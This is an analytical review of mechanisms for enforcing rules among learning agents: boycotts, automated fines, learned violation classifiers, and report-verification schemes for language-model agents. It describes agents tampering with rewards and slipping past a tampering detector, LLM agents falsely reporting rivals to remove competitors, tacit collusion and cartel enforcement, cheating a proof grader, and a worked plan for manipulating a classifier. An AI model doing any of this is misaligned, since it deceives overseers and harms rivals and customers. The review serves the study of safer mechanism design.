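| *B* = 0.5 | 963.8 | 1,013.9 | 791.2 | 1,045.0 |
| *B* = 1 | 949.5 | 891.7 | 777.8 | 969.0 |
| *B* = 1.5 | 948.6 | 871.7 | 762.2 | 869.6 |
| *B* = 2 | 909.9 | 818.0 | 703.1 | 859.6 |

If everyone had complied, the violator would have collected 984.7 apples in the quota game and 887.2 in the greed game. Complying therefore becomes the better choice at *B* = 1 in the quota game and at *B* = 1.5 in the greed game, where the advantage is only about 18 apples.

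By this reference's own calculation, raising the boycott ratio *B* from 0 to 2 in the quota game left the violator with 245 fewer apples and the four compliant agents with 264 fewer between them. An owner who cared only about apples would want their agent to follow the rule but leave the boycotting to others. Sun and colleagues built the boycott into every compliant agent, so they did not test whether it would continue if owners could opt out. They warn that a high ratio could reduce the share of agents that comply, much as high taxes encourage evasion.

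The figures also show no benefit from the quota itself. Without a boycott, the five agents together collected about 4,967 apples when one broke the rule and 4,924 when all kept it. Sun and colleagues justify the rule as a way to help the resource survive in the long term, which these totals don't measure.

In a third experiment, eight of ten agents always complied, and the researchers trained the other two in every combination of complying and violating, with *B* = 2. Without the boycott, each of the two collected more apples by violating, whatever the other did. With the boycott, a lone violator collected 481 apples but would have collected 728 by complying. When both violated, they collected 678 each, and either would have gained only 5 by switching to compliance.

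The reward formula may explain this. It averages over violators, so a second violator halves the weight that compliant agents place on the first one's losses, and this kind of boycott weakens as violations spread.

The researchers fixed which agents would comply in each of these experiments, so no violator changed its behavior. Comparing the agents' earnings showed that a violator would earn more by complying, but not that it would learn to do so.

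### What the detector's mistakes would do

A simple check on how many apples an agent takes detected violations of the quota rule with 100% accuracy. Greed is harder to detect, so Sun and colleagues trained a neural network on records of the apples that agents collected. They used 10,000 records, half from violators, and set aside a fifth for testing. They describe the accuracy as high, and better with longer records, but show it only in a graph and do not separate missed violators from false accusations. They did not measure how errors affect the boycott, and list this as an open question.

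Accuracy on an evenly split test can be misleading. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time about violators and compliant agents alike. With one violator among five agents, about 17% of its accusations would fall on innocent ones, and with one among twenty, half would. (The error rate is invented and the calculation is this reference's own.)

The violator in the greed game was also always the strong agent. The paper does not report how many compliant records came from strong agents. If few did, the network may have learned to recognise strength instead of greed.

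A false accusation would lead the other agents to compete with an innocent one for its apples. It could also disrupt the innocent agent's learning, because the formula as written counts an agent's own reward if the detector accuses it. If the detector accused nobody else, *B* = 1 would cancel that agent's reward, and *B* = 2 would reverse it, teaching the agent to avoid apples.

Compliant agents have less reason to want false accusations than they would under a bounty, because a violator's income counts against them. But they can still benefit from some false accusations, because their loss depends on the average income of the accused agents. If the only violator earns 10 points, each compliant agent loses 10 at *B* = 1. If the detector also accuses an innocent agent that earns nothing, the average falls to 5, and so does the loss. Agents that could influence the detector would therefore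 gain by getting it to accuse low earners. The agents here have no such influence, unlike those in Vinitsky and colleagues' work, whose classifiers learn from other agents' sanctions.

### Fines without enforcers

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, propose that separate programs, rather than the agents, punish violations. A public "governance graph" lists the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and what moves an agent from one to another. A program called the Oracle looks for violations in public records, and another, the Controller, applies the listed penalty. No agent receives a reward for punishing.

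In their basic model, an agent's payoff *u* becomes *u* − *S* when it breaks a rule. If the penalty *S* is larger than anything an agent could gain by the violation, complying is the better choice. This assumes that the Oracle catches every violation. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title, allow for missed violations with the condition

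*pS* ≥ Δ*π*,

where *p* is the chance that a violation leads to a penalty and Δ*π* is the gain from breaking the rule. A gain of 100 and a 50% chance of a penalty require *S* to be at least 200. But the condition still leaves out false accusations. If an agent that complies faces the same penalty with probability *q*, the condition should be (*p* − *q*)*S* ≥ Δ*π*. With *q* = 10%, the necessary penalty rises to 250. (The extension and the numbers are this reference's own.)

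Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the proposal in a simulated market where two firms, each run by a language model, decide how much of two goods to produce. Such firms can collude without discussing it, by each specialising in one good. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three regimes. Severe collusion appeared in 50% of runs with no rules, 44.4% with a written prohibition in the prompt, and 5.6% with the governance graph, which imposed fines rising from 35% to 100% of a round's profit.

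That is a large drop, but the Oracle detects collusion from concentration and specialisation, the same two quantities the paper uses to measure it. Firms that learned to stay just under the thresholds would look competitive on both measures. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds invite this sort of gaming. Profits also fell by about 16%, but the fines caused part of that fall, which makes it weaker evidence of competition.

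The Controller imposed 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, so the penalties also did not simply deter collusion from the start. Either the firms kept colluding or the Oracle accused firms that were competing. The researchers chose thresholds to make false accusations rare, accepting that they would miss some early violations, but the main text gives no error rate that would show which happened.

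Automatic penalties remove the need to motivate enforcers, and with it the second-order free-rider problem. No agent can collect a bounty by provoking a violation or faking evidence of one, and training need not reward any agent for another's loss. But a firm may profit from its rival's punishment, because a suspended firm produces nothing for several rounds and leaves its only competitor with the whole market. The Controller suspended firms only 12 times and refused 244 other requests because the evidence had not lasted long enough. The paper doesn't examine whether firms tried to get each other suspended.

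The proposal still depends on what Pierucci and colleagues call monitoring, adjudication and enforcement. The Oracle can make the same mistakes as the detector in the boycott design, and there is no enforcer who might decline to punish in a doubtful case. Someone must also have the power to take an agent's earnings or exclude it, and Sun and colleagues assumed nobody had that power.

Pierucci and colleagues argue that their approach scales well because designers need to check the graph only once and each new agent adds only one more to monitor. This seems optimistic for collusion, which is a pattern across several agents. To detect it, an Oracle has to compare agents with one another, and the number of possible comparisons grows faster than the number of agents.

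Both papers also suggest using the mechanism's verdicts to train new agents, for example by rewarding them for profit minus penalties. An agent trained this way would learn to avoid whatever the Oracle penalises, including harmless behaviour penalised by mistake, and would have no reason to avoid collusion the Oracle misses.

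## A violation classifier learned from other agents' punishments

Sun and colleagues could train a detector because they already knew which agents in their records had broken the rule. Vinitsky and colleagues used no predefined rule. In their Classifier Norm Model, each agent learns what counts as a violation by observing whom the group punishes, and then earns a reward for punishing the same behaviour. The 2021 design uses small networks trained from scratch, but a similar question now comes up in training language models, which is whether a model that supplies rewards should keep learning from the agents it rewards.

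### From public sanctions to a reward

Agents in this design keep their rewards and policies private, but all of them can see every sanction. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to a database that stores every honk of a car horn along with dash-cam footage. Car companies could take part without revealing their software, and human drivers could take part too.

An agent has a "sanctioning opportunity" whenever another agent is within range of its zapping beam. Firing counts as disapproval, and holding fire counts as approval. For each opportunity, every agent receives a record of what the enforcer saw just before it decided, *c*, and of whether it fired, *z* = 1 or 0. Training then works as follows:

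1. Each agent trains its own classifier, Ψ, to predict from the image *c* how likely the enforcer was to fire.
2. When the agent has an opportunity of its own, its classifier assesses the scene. An output of 0.5 or more means "violation", and the agent's policy receives this label as an extra input.
3. If the agent fires, it earns +α when the label is "violation" and −β when it is not. Holding fire earns nothing either way.
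4. The agent's policy learns from this added reward together with its ordinary reward, and its shots become new training data for everyone's classifiers.

The classifier learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all opportunities:

−[*z* log Ψ(*c*) + (1 − *z*) log(1 − Ψ(*c*))].

If the enforcer fired, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, while an output of 0.1 gives 2.3. Training therefore pushes the output towards what enforcers did.

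The enforcer sees the label before it fires, so it earns the reward α for every shot at a labelled target, however weak the evidence behind the label. If it could not see the label, it would need a two-thirds chance of earning α to break even, because the penalty β is twice α by default.

The label also requires less disapproval than the 0.5 threshold suggests. For each update, the researchers sample 32 opportunities at which an agent fired and 1,024 at which it did not, and give the two sets equal weight. By this reference's own calculation, a classifier that fitted such data perfectly would output at least 0.5 exactly when

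P(shot | scene) ≥ P(shot),

meaning that agents fire in such scenes at least as often as they do on average. If agents fire at 3% of all opportunities, a type of target that they hit 4% of the time counts as a violator, even though they leave it alone 96% of the time. Even in a very peaceful group, whoever gets hit slightly more than average will be labelled a violator.

### Two games that require agreement

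Vinitsky and colleagues tested the design in two games where agents have to do some unrewarded work and agree on which work to do.

Allelopathic Harvest closely resembles the altar game. Its sixteen agents again do best if they all plant berries of one colour, though half prefer red and half prefer green. A grey agent is usually free-riding. But no altar shows which colour is right.

In Clean Up with Startup Problem, agents eat apples worth 1 point each. Two types of pollution hold back the apples' growth, and cleaning helps only if the agents concentrate on one type. If they clean both equally, no apples grow. An agent takes on the colour of the pollution it last cleaned and turns grey if it eats more than 20 apples in a row without cleaning.

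In both games, the first hit from a beam freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts takes 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for another 25 steps. Agents also have a selfish reason to fire, because a frozen rival can't compete for food.

### As much punishment, aimed differently

The researchers ran the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times. In both, groups using the classifier earned more in total than groups of plain learners. On average, more than half of the berries ended up the same colour, and agents in the cleaning game usually settled on one type of pollution. The totals account for the points that punished agents lost but exclude the added rewards for punishing. Results varied widely between runs, and the paper shows the gains only in graphs.

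Agents with the classifier fired their beams about as often as plain learners in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game. The groups therefore did not earn more simply by hitting each other less, and Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that the agents must have used their beams differently. As evidence, they point to the berry game, where free-riders and agents that planted the second most common colour were more likely to be hit than those that planted the dominant one, and this gap was wider with the classifier.

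The paper does not count wrongful sanctions. Doing so would be hard because, as Vinitsky and colleagues state, nothing in these games is objectively right or wrong, and a violation is whatever the group has sanctioned before. They suspect that the classifier first learned simple patterns, such as hitting agents of a certain colour or hitting an agent that might compete for a visible berry, so some of the group's norms may have begun as attacks over food.

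### Three changes to the design

The researchers changed one part of the design at a time in the cleaning game, with ten runs for each change, to find out which parts mattered.

**Letting the classifier keep learning.** In the main experiments, the researchers stopped training the classifier partway through, after 50 million steps in the cleaning game, but kept training the agents' policies. When the classifier kept learning too, the group's earnings rose sharply and then quickly fell.

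Vinitsky and colleagues offer two possible explanations but could not establish which is right. One is that agents stop free-riding very quickly but still fire at random, so their shots hit cooperative agents and the classifier learns to label cooperation as a violation. The other is "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses what it has learned once it stops seeing examples. On this explanation, when nobody free-rides, the classifier forgets that free-riding was a violation, and free-riding returns.

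The balanced training data make the first explanation more plausible. If all remaining shots are random, agents fire equally often in every kind of scene, so a perfectly trained classifier would output exactly 0.5 everywhere, which is the threshold (this reference's own calculation). Who counts as a violator would then depend on small chance variations in the data, and the added reward would reinforce those chance patterns into habits.

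When sanctions were private, so that each agent's classifier learned only from sanctions that agent had seen, groups did better than plain learners but worse than groups with public sanctions. Each classifier had fewer examples to learn from, so it probably learned the norm less accurately.

The researchers also tested a weaker penalty, setting both α and β to 0.9 instead of 1 and 2. An apple is worth 1 point, so an agent could now profit by hitting a target labelled innocent if doing so gained it one more apple. Earnings fell slightly but stayed above those of plain learners.

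The berry game had the same weakness from the beginning. Its α was 0.2 and its β was 0.4, while a berry was worth 1 or 2 points. An agent that won one extra berry by hitting an innocent rival therefore made a net gain of at least 0.6 points. The classifier helped anyway, which suggests either that such attacks seldom won a berry or that the group could tolerate them.

### How a group can teach the classifier that innocents are violators

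Enforcers' shots determine the labels, and the labels determine which shots earn a reward, so a mistake can reinforce itself. Random firing, as in the first explanation for the unfrozen classifier's failure, could start this process even if no agent gained from it. An agent could also start it on purpose by punishing innocent targets until the other agents' classifiers label them violators. Vinitsky and colleagues did not test for deliberate manipulation.

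The relative threshold would make it fairly easy. Suppose that one of the 16 agents in the berry game prefers red berries and wants the others to punish anyone who plants green ones. It fires at green planters at half its opportunities and otherwise behaves like everyone else. (The rates below are invented, and the calculation is this reference's own.)

| Target | Share of opportunities | Chance of being hit before | Chance of being hit with one manipulator |
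|---|---|---|---|
| Free-rider | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Green planter | 10% | 1% | 4.1% |
| Other planter | 80% | 1% | 1% |
| Average | – | 2.9% | 3.2% |

Green planters are now hit more often than average, so a classifier trained on these data would label them violators. All 16 agents would then earn 0.2 for each shot at a green planter, instead of losing 0.4. If they came to hit green planters as often as they hit free-riders, the average would rise only to 4.8%, and the label would persist even if the manipulator stopped.

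With private sanctions, the manipulator could influence only the agents that saw it fire. But each shot would influence those agents more, because they would have fewer other examples to learn from.

Ordinary training gives the agents in these games little reason to learn this strategy. The manipulator loses 0.4 for every shot until the label changes, and it benefits only after the classifiers have retrained. The agents discount future rewards by 1% per step, so a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value. Accidental drift therefore better explains what happened in the unfrozen runs. But participants who plan further ahead could still have reason to use the strategy. A car company, for example, could have its cars honk at a rival's model until everyone's classifier treated any car of that model as driving badly.

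*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formalises the problem. It calls a reward-learning process "riggable" if an agent's behaviour can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. In the paper's example, a child will take up whatever career a parent recommends. The mother is certain to say banker and the father doctor, so the child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask. A process is "uninfluenceable" if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent cannot change. The Classifier Norm Model does not meet this condition while its classifiers are learning, because the labels depend on what the agents do. The paper also proves that with a riggable process, an agent may accept a sure loss under every reward function it might end up with, in order to influence which one it learns.

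### Learners that change the data behind their rewards

Experiments have shown learners exploiting this kind of influence, though not yet among agents that punish one another.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that can make their own task easier. In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers whose average is zero. The best prediction for each is zero, but a higher prediction for one makes the other easier to predict next time. A plain learner did not exploit this. When the researchers added population-based training, which regularly replaces the worst-performing learners with copies of the best, the learners often did.

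In the Classifier Norm Model, short-sightedness discourages agents from manipulating the classifier. A designer who trains many groups and copies the most successful agents might remove that protection without changing any agent's reward. Agents that happened to push the classifier in a profitable direction would earn more later and be more likely to be copied.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, moving learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from changes it had made. It worked in their simple tests but not in a simulated recommendation system, where learners can improve their results by changing users' interests. In the Classifier Norm Model, the equivalent would be to move agents between groups with separate classifiers.

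Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, gave a single agent a more direct opportunity to tamper with its reward. The agent collected apples in a three-dimensional world where the distance between two blocks recorded its reward, and it could push the blocks. A standard agent learned to tamper with them in 78% of episodes and earned a true score of 1.0, compared with 14.8 for an agent that could not alter its reward.

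The researchers trained a neural network to detect tampering, using examples labelled as tampering or honest. The detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent it had not seen in training, and it never interrupted an honest agent. But when a new agent trained with the detector's output as a penalty, it still tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without triggering the detector. The agent had learned to move the blocks alternately, a little at a time. A detector can be very accurate on the behaviour in its test set and still fail once an agent has a reason to evade it.

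### What freezing can and cannot do

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, distinguishes two ways of exploiting a learned reward. An agent can game the reward model by finding behaviour that the model scores too highly, or tamper with the process that produces the reward, including the feedback that trains the model. Freezing a classifier prevents further tampering with its training data but leaves the classifier open to gaming, because further training can no longer correct its mistakes.

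Freezing also comes too late to stop manipulation early in training, and it makes the effects of that manipulation permanent. Vinitsky and colleagues chose when to freeze the classifier by finding when its accuracy passed 90%, and in the cleaning game they tried two points and chose the earlier. But they measured accuracy against the group's sanctions. If the group had been punishing innocent agents, a classifier that labelled those agents violators would have scored well.

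In an early version of the berry game, there was little left to plant once nearly all the berries were the same colour, so hard-working planters turned grey after eating and looked like free-riders. They learned to recolour berries quickly to avoid this. The researchers protected honest planters by making agents less likely to turn grey as one colour took over, but the planters' behaviour shows how easily agents can start working to look good to a classifier.

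Freezing a learned reward can also cause problems when training language models. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trains a model against a reward learned from examples of good responses. When the researchers froze the reward, the model could raise its score by changing the length of its responses without behaving better. Updating the reward during training helped correct this, and the researchers saw no instability in their runs.

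Continued updating is safer when some of the data are beyond the agents' control. The language model's reward keeps comparing the model's latest responses with human demonstrations, which the model cannot alter. The classifier in the cleaning game learns only from the agents' own sanctions, so continued updates did damage there.

### Labels and audits from outside

A designer could provide that kind of data by having someone outside the group check a sample of cases and give them correct labels. *MemReward* (2026) trains language models in a similar way when correct labels are scarce. It takes 20% of its rewards from verified answers and predicts the rest with a model that it freezes early to prevent a feedback loop. Performance stays close to that of training on verified answers alone. The paper studies only random prediction errors and explicitly excludes cases where the trained model learns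 to exploit the predictor.

The outside labels have to cover what agents are doing now. Uesato and colleagues had accurate labels, but their examples came from earlier agents and did not include the tactic the new agent found. A designer should therefore keep labelling fresh cases and reserve some for testing, so that neither the classifier nor the agents can adapt to them. This removes some of the appeal of the Classifier Norm Model, which does not require anyone to know the rule in advance.

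By contrast, *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates a reward model using the outputs of the language model it is training, without additional human labels or outside judges. It filters this feedback and reports consistent gains. But it evaluates only fairly small models, mainly using automatic benchmarks and judgements by other language models. Good results in such tests would not rule out errors that the judges share.

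Another option is to reward agents for honest labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes for cases where nobody can observe the truth, including some that reward people for agreeing with one another. The Classifier Norm Model already rewards agreement, which helps little when the group agrees to punish the innocent.

A designer can also limit each agent's influence. Uesato and colleagues had their agent sample two actions at each step, carry out one and learn only from a supervisor's rating of the other. Tampering then earned the agent nothing, because the inflated rating went to an unrelated action. With the better of two versions of this method, tampering fell to 6%, the same rate as for an agent whose reward could not be altered.

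A comparable step for punishing agents would be to train the classifier that determines each agent's reward without that agent's own sanctions. An agent could still influence its reward by getting others to copy its punishments. The proof by Uesato and colleagues also assumes that tampering raises or lowers all ratings by the same amount. An agent that gets green planters labelled as violators raises the reward only for punishing them, so the proof would not apply.

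*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) presents a more general method for certifying how well a model withstands an attacker that adapts as the model learns. Its tests include a reward model, but a very simple one that adds up weighted features of a text. Extending the guarantee to classifiers that learn from images would be harder, especially if several agents manipulated them together.

An outside audit also has to check individual labels. If a classifier swapped the labels of equal numbers of guilty and innocent agents, it would report as many violations as before, so an auditor who checked only the total would miss the error. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar problem with an agent about to play chess, whose colour will be decided by a coin toss. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins. It then earns its reward by losing, but the process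 still passes a test of averages because each reward function remains 50% likely.

### Agreeing on a bad norm

An honest group with an accurate classifier can still enforce a bad norm. In some runs of the berry game, the agents settled on planting blue berries, though no agent prefers blue to red or green. If the agents happen to plant a lot of blue early and punish free-riders, the classifier learns to classify planting blue as acceptable, and the agents punish anyone who tries to switch. At equal harvests, switching from blue to red would benefit half the agents and hurt none.

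Agreeing on blue can still be better than not agreeing. By this reference's own calculation from the game's growth rule, a field of one colour produces about three times as many berries as an evenly mixed one. Given the agents' tastes, an all-blue field is worth about 2.25 times as much as a mixed one, and an all-red field about 3.4 times as much. The calculation leaves out limits on how quickly berries can regrow and how many the agents can eat. You therefore couldn't tell from a rise in the group's earnings that it had chosen a poor norm.

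A norm can also serve the group at the expense of outsiders. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) studied language-model agents that set prices for competing firms. A cartel keeps prices high so that its members can share what a monopolist would earn. It lasts only if the members punish anyone who undercuts the others, even though this "violation" gives customers a lower price.

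Tran and Yu trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against a scripted rival that usually charged the monopoly price but often cut it by 10% to 25%. The model learned to match its rival's last price. When they paired the trained model with a copy of itself, both copies typically charged twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit.

To test whether anything was keeping these prices up, the researchers duplicated the market in mid-run, forced one firm to cut its price by 10%, and compared the result with an unchanged duplicate. The other firm matched the cut in full, and in the first run the firm that cut its price ended up worse off. By this test, the copies enforced the cartel in four of nine training runs, two of them narrowly. Prices and profits alone could not be used to tell whether the copies would enforce it, because a model trained against a rival that only copied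 prices reached the same prices and profits, yet its copies ignored the cut, so undercutting was profitable.

The enforcement was weak. In most of these pairs, price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, though cuts of 20% were not. Larger models did not consistently enforce cartels either. Of nine language-model agents that received instructions but no training in the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions.

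No agent in this study received a bounty or learned from a violation classifier. The enforcement was a by-product of learning to profit from a cheating rival. But a classifier trained on such firms' reactions could learn to label price cuts as violations, and a reward based on its labels would give the firms another reason to punish competition.

The study also suggests how such a reward might strengthen a cartel. A costly price war would have deterred the cheating rival and been profitable over time, but no language model learned to start one on its own, because the models almost never tried it. When Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the model's responses to cheating with a price war and let it learn from the results, it started price wars itself in all four runs. In three of those runs, it did so mostly in situations like the ones where the researchers had forced a price war. A bounty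 for punishing price cuts could also lead a model to learn this behavior, by making its first few attempts profitable.

The forced price cut would also work as an audit of a violation classifier. An auditor could copy a running system, make one agent do something harmless or useful, and see whether the others punish that agent. This would show whom the agents have learned to punish because of the classifier, which the group's earnings would not show.

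## False reports among language-model agents, and mechanisms that resist them

An agent that can report a rival can try to get it punished without corrupting a classifier's training data. Online platforms often rely on users to report one another, then decide what to do. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied this kind of reporting among competing language models. They paid no bounty, so a reporter could gain only the removal of a competitor, but that was enough to lead some agents to accuse others falsely.

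A reporter here is an enforcer that can't impose the sanction itself. The sanction is always removal by the platform, after which the target earns nothing for the rest of the run.

### Three settings, half good and half bad

Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds in one of three settings:

- In social media marketing, 16, 32 or 64 agents each advertise a product. Every round, 64 simulated users vote for the post they like best, or abstain, and an agent earns its number of votes. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, forbid deceptive claims and discrimination, among other things.
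- In the chatbot competition, the same numbers of agents meet in random pairs and answer the same request. Five simulated users vote, and the winner earns 1. The rules come from OpenAI's policies and cover harmful content, privacy and accuracy.
- In fishing, 4 to 20 agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. Each may take up to 100 fish a round and earns 1 for each. If a harvest leaves fewer than 100 fish, the fishery collapses and nobody earns any more. The rules, adapted from a United Nations code, require sustainable fishing and honest statements about catches.

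The researchers gave every agent the rules and told it that reporting violations was its responsibility. Half the agents in each population were "good" and half "bad".

They produced bad agents by fine-tuning and by prompting. For fine-tuning, they trained Qwen3-Next-80B on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with advertising, fishing or reports. They trained the good agents in those runs on the same amount of good advice and secure code. For prompting, they wrote three prompts. One told the agent to win at all costs but did not mention enforcement, another hinted that it could use the enforcement system to get rid of competitors, and the last explicitly told it to use reports to get rid of them. The good agents in those runs had a friendly prompt that asked them to report any violations they saw.

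Three settings and four kinds of bad agent make 12 combinations, and the researchers ran each configuration with 8 random seeds.

A language model, GPT-5-mini, judged afterwards which agents had broken the rules. A stronger judge that read whole transcripts agreed with it on 81% to 89% of agents. Where they differed, GPT-5-mini had usually missed a violation, so Ye and Steinhardt call their violation rates conservative. These misses inflate the count of false reports, because a report on a violator that GPT-5-mini missed counts as false. Some of the "false" reports below were therefore probably true. By this reference's calculation from their figures, the stronger judge found violations by 13% of the agents that GPT-5-mini had cleared in marketing, 28% in the chatbot competition and 37% in fishing.

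### Accusing rivals without a reward

The simplest mechanism, Naive, removes every agent that anyone reports. Under Naive, the fine-tuned bad agents broke the rules much more often than the good agents in all three settings. In marketing and the chatbot competition, the bad agents also filed a much larger share of false reports, and the platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

Nobody had trained these agents to misuse reports. The result also held for a second model, GPT-OSS-120B. More fine-tuning strengthened the result. As the number of training examples rose from 10,000 to 20,000, good agents filed more accurate reports and bad agents filed more false ones.

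In their private reasoning, some bad agents cited competition as a motive for reporting others. One reported another agent because that agent's product seemed to be "a direct competitor". Good agents reasoned this way far less often.

Removing an innocent rival is worth as much to such an agent as removing a guilty one, and under Naive a report costs nothing. The break-even probability is therefore zero. The gain can still be tiny. If 64 voters split their votes evenly among 16 agents, each agent gets 4, and removing one raises the others to about 4.27. Among 64 agents, each gets 1, and a removal raises the rest to about 1.016, a gain about one-seventeenth as large. (The calculation is this reference's own.)

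False reports were nevertheless about as common in large groups as in small ones. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that agents may benefit from abuse whenever it is available, or that current models may not be sophisticated enough to adjust to the level of competition. Both explanations remain possible, since an agent concerned only with its reward has reason to file a false report for even a tiny gain if reporting doesn't reduce that reward.

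In marketing and the chatbot competition, ordering the prompted agents to win at all costs raised false reports only modestly. Their false reports came close to the fine-tuned agents' level only when the prompt hinted at using the enforcement system against competitors.

### Why the fine-tuned agents were truthful about fishing

In fishing, the fine-tuned bad agents' reports were mostly accurate, and even Naive removed bad agents faster than good ones.

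Ye and Steinhardt take this as a sign of strategy. In marketing, every competitor draws votes whether or not it follows the rules, so removing any of them helps. In fishing, an agent that overfishes reduces everyone else's future catch, so removing it is worth more than removing a careful one. The lake's growth rule supports this. By this reference's calculation, the stock regrows by at most 225 fish a round, while four agents fishing at the limit take 400, so even an agent that overfishes has good reason to report others for overfishing.

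The explanation fits the chatbot competition less well. An agent there earns rewards by winning its own match, and it faces one opponent per round however many agents remain. Removing a strong rival improves its chances in the next match, removing an average one leaves them unchanged, and removing a weak one slightly lowers them. The agents may have been thinking about rank instead. Early versions of this setting produced few reports, so the researchers had told all agents, good and bad, to think about improving their standing on the leaderboard and about whether their last opponent had broken a rule. Mentioning these together may have suggested a link between reporting and standing that the rewards only partly supported.

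Agents could also see more in fishing, where everyone's last catch was public, than in marketing, where they saw between 4 and 16 top posts, or in the chatbot competition, where they saw only their opponent's answer. Visible offences are easier to report accurately, but visibility alone doesn't keep agents honest. In fishing, agents with the win-at-all-costs prompt saw the same catches as the fine-tuned agents but filed false reports far more often, so many that most of the population was gone within three rounds. In the comparison of the two judges, GPT-5-mini flagged 55% of agents in fishing and 56% in the chatbot competition, so fishing didn't have more offenders to accuse.

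Agents in another experiment also reported truthfully when cheats were using up a resource they needed. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how 100 agents running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The first accepted proof of a problem closed it to everyone else. When some agents found a way to fool the grader, 24% of the group responded by auditing, boycotting or complaining, without being told to. Honest agents stood to gain by exposing the cheats because the supply of open problems was shrinking.

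Their complaints went to a channel nobody read during the run, and 62% of the agents never noticed the cheating. Penalties for false reports can't help when true reports are missing or unread.

### Checking the report, then punishing the reporter

The second mechanism, Checked, passes each report to a verifier, the small language model Qwen3-0.6B. Ye and Steinhardt chose a small verifier because a large one would cost too much at scale. The verifier reads the rules, the target's visible actions over the last three rounds and the reporter's stated reason. It returns 0, 0.5 or 1, and the platform removes the target only if the score is 1. Later experiments use monitors that make mistakes to examine how much evidence a sanction should require.

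Checked has two weaknesses. Every report uses up a check, however unreliable its source, and an agent whose report fails can file another in the next round without penalty.

Backfire, the third mechanism, removes the reporter when the verifier rejects its report. This stops repeated false reports, but it punishes one honest mistake as harshly as repeated, deliberate lying. The verifier also makes mistakes, so Backfire can remove an agent for reporting a real violation.

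It would also give a self-interested agent little reason to report anyone. Suppose *n* marketing agents share *V* votes equally and the verifier is always right. A successful report raises the reporter's income from *V*/*n* to *V*/(*n* − 1), a gain of *V*/[*n*(*n* − 1)] per round. A rejected one costs it *V*/*n* per round. Put into the break-even formula, these amounts give

*p* > (*V*/*n*) / (*V*/[*n*(*n* − 1)] + *V*/*n*) = (*n* − 1)/*n*.

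A reporter would have to be 94% sure of the target's guilt among 16 agents, and 98% sure among 64 (this reference's own derivation). All the remaining agents share the benefit of a removal, but only the reporter takes the risk, which is the second-order free-rider problem again.

The agents in the experiment had little chance to reason like this. Their instructions said that a report might get its target banned, but mentioned no penalty for the reporter. Each round they saw a list of banned agents, but not who had reported whom or which reports the verifier had upheld. Backfire therefore worked mainly by removing false reporters from the game, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether it would deter them.

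A warning might change agents' behaviour, but not always as the designer intends. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put language-model agents in teams with a shared chat and told them not to discuss their coding tasks. The researchers told half of the 420 teams that a human auditor reviewed the chat, and the prohibited discussion doubled in those teams.

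### A reputation for accurate reports

The fourth mechanism, RepVote, keeps a running estimate of how reliable each reporter is:

*ρ* = (*α* + *v*) / (*α* + *β* + *v* + *f*).

Here *v* is the number of the agent's reports that the verifier has upheld, and *f* is the number it has rejected. Ye and Steinhardt set the constants *α* to 2 and *β* to 1, so a new agent starts as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one, with a reputation of 2/3.

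When an agent reports a target, the platform adds the agent's reputation to the target's suspicion score. Once that score reaches 2/3, the verifier checks the target. The platform then updates the reputation of every agent whose report contributed and resets the score to zero. One report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check, but a report from a less trusted agent must be combined with others.

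Reputation thus determines whether the verifier checks a target, but the verifier still determines guilt. Unlike under Backfire, a false report never removes the agent that made it.

EscRepVote, the fifth mechanism, makes each further false report more damaging than the last:

*ρ* = (*α* + *v*) / (*α* + *β* + *v* + *k* × *f*(*f* + 1)/2).

With *k* = 3, the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9.

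Take a newcomer whose first report is false. Under RepVote its reputation falls from 2/3 to 2/(3 + 1) = 1/2. Under EscRepVote it falls to 2/(3 + 3) = 1/3. To return to 2/3, it needs a number of valid reports *v* such that

(2 + *v*)/(6 + *v*) = 2/3,

which gives *v* = 6. After two false reports the penalty is 3 + 6 = 9, the equation becomes (2 + *v*)/(12 + *v*) = 2/3, and the agent needs 18 valid reports in all. The table applies the same formulas to a third false report.

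| False reports | RepVote: reputation | RepVote: valid reports to regain 2/3 | EscRepVote: reputation | EscRepVote: valid reports to regain 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/3 | 6 |
| 2 | 2/5 | 4 | 1/6 | 18 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 6 | 2/21 | 36 |

### Mixing true reports with false ones

RepVote's weakness is what Ye and Steinhardt call reputation laundering. An agent files two true reports, which raise its reputation from 2/3 to 4/5, and then a false one, which lowers its reputation back to 2/3. It can repeat this forever, and each false report will still be enough by itself to trigger a check.

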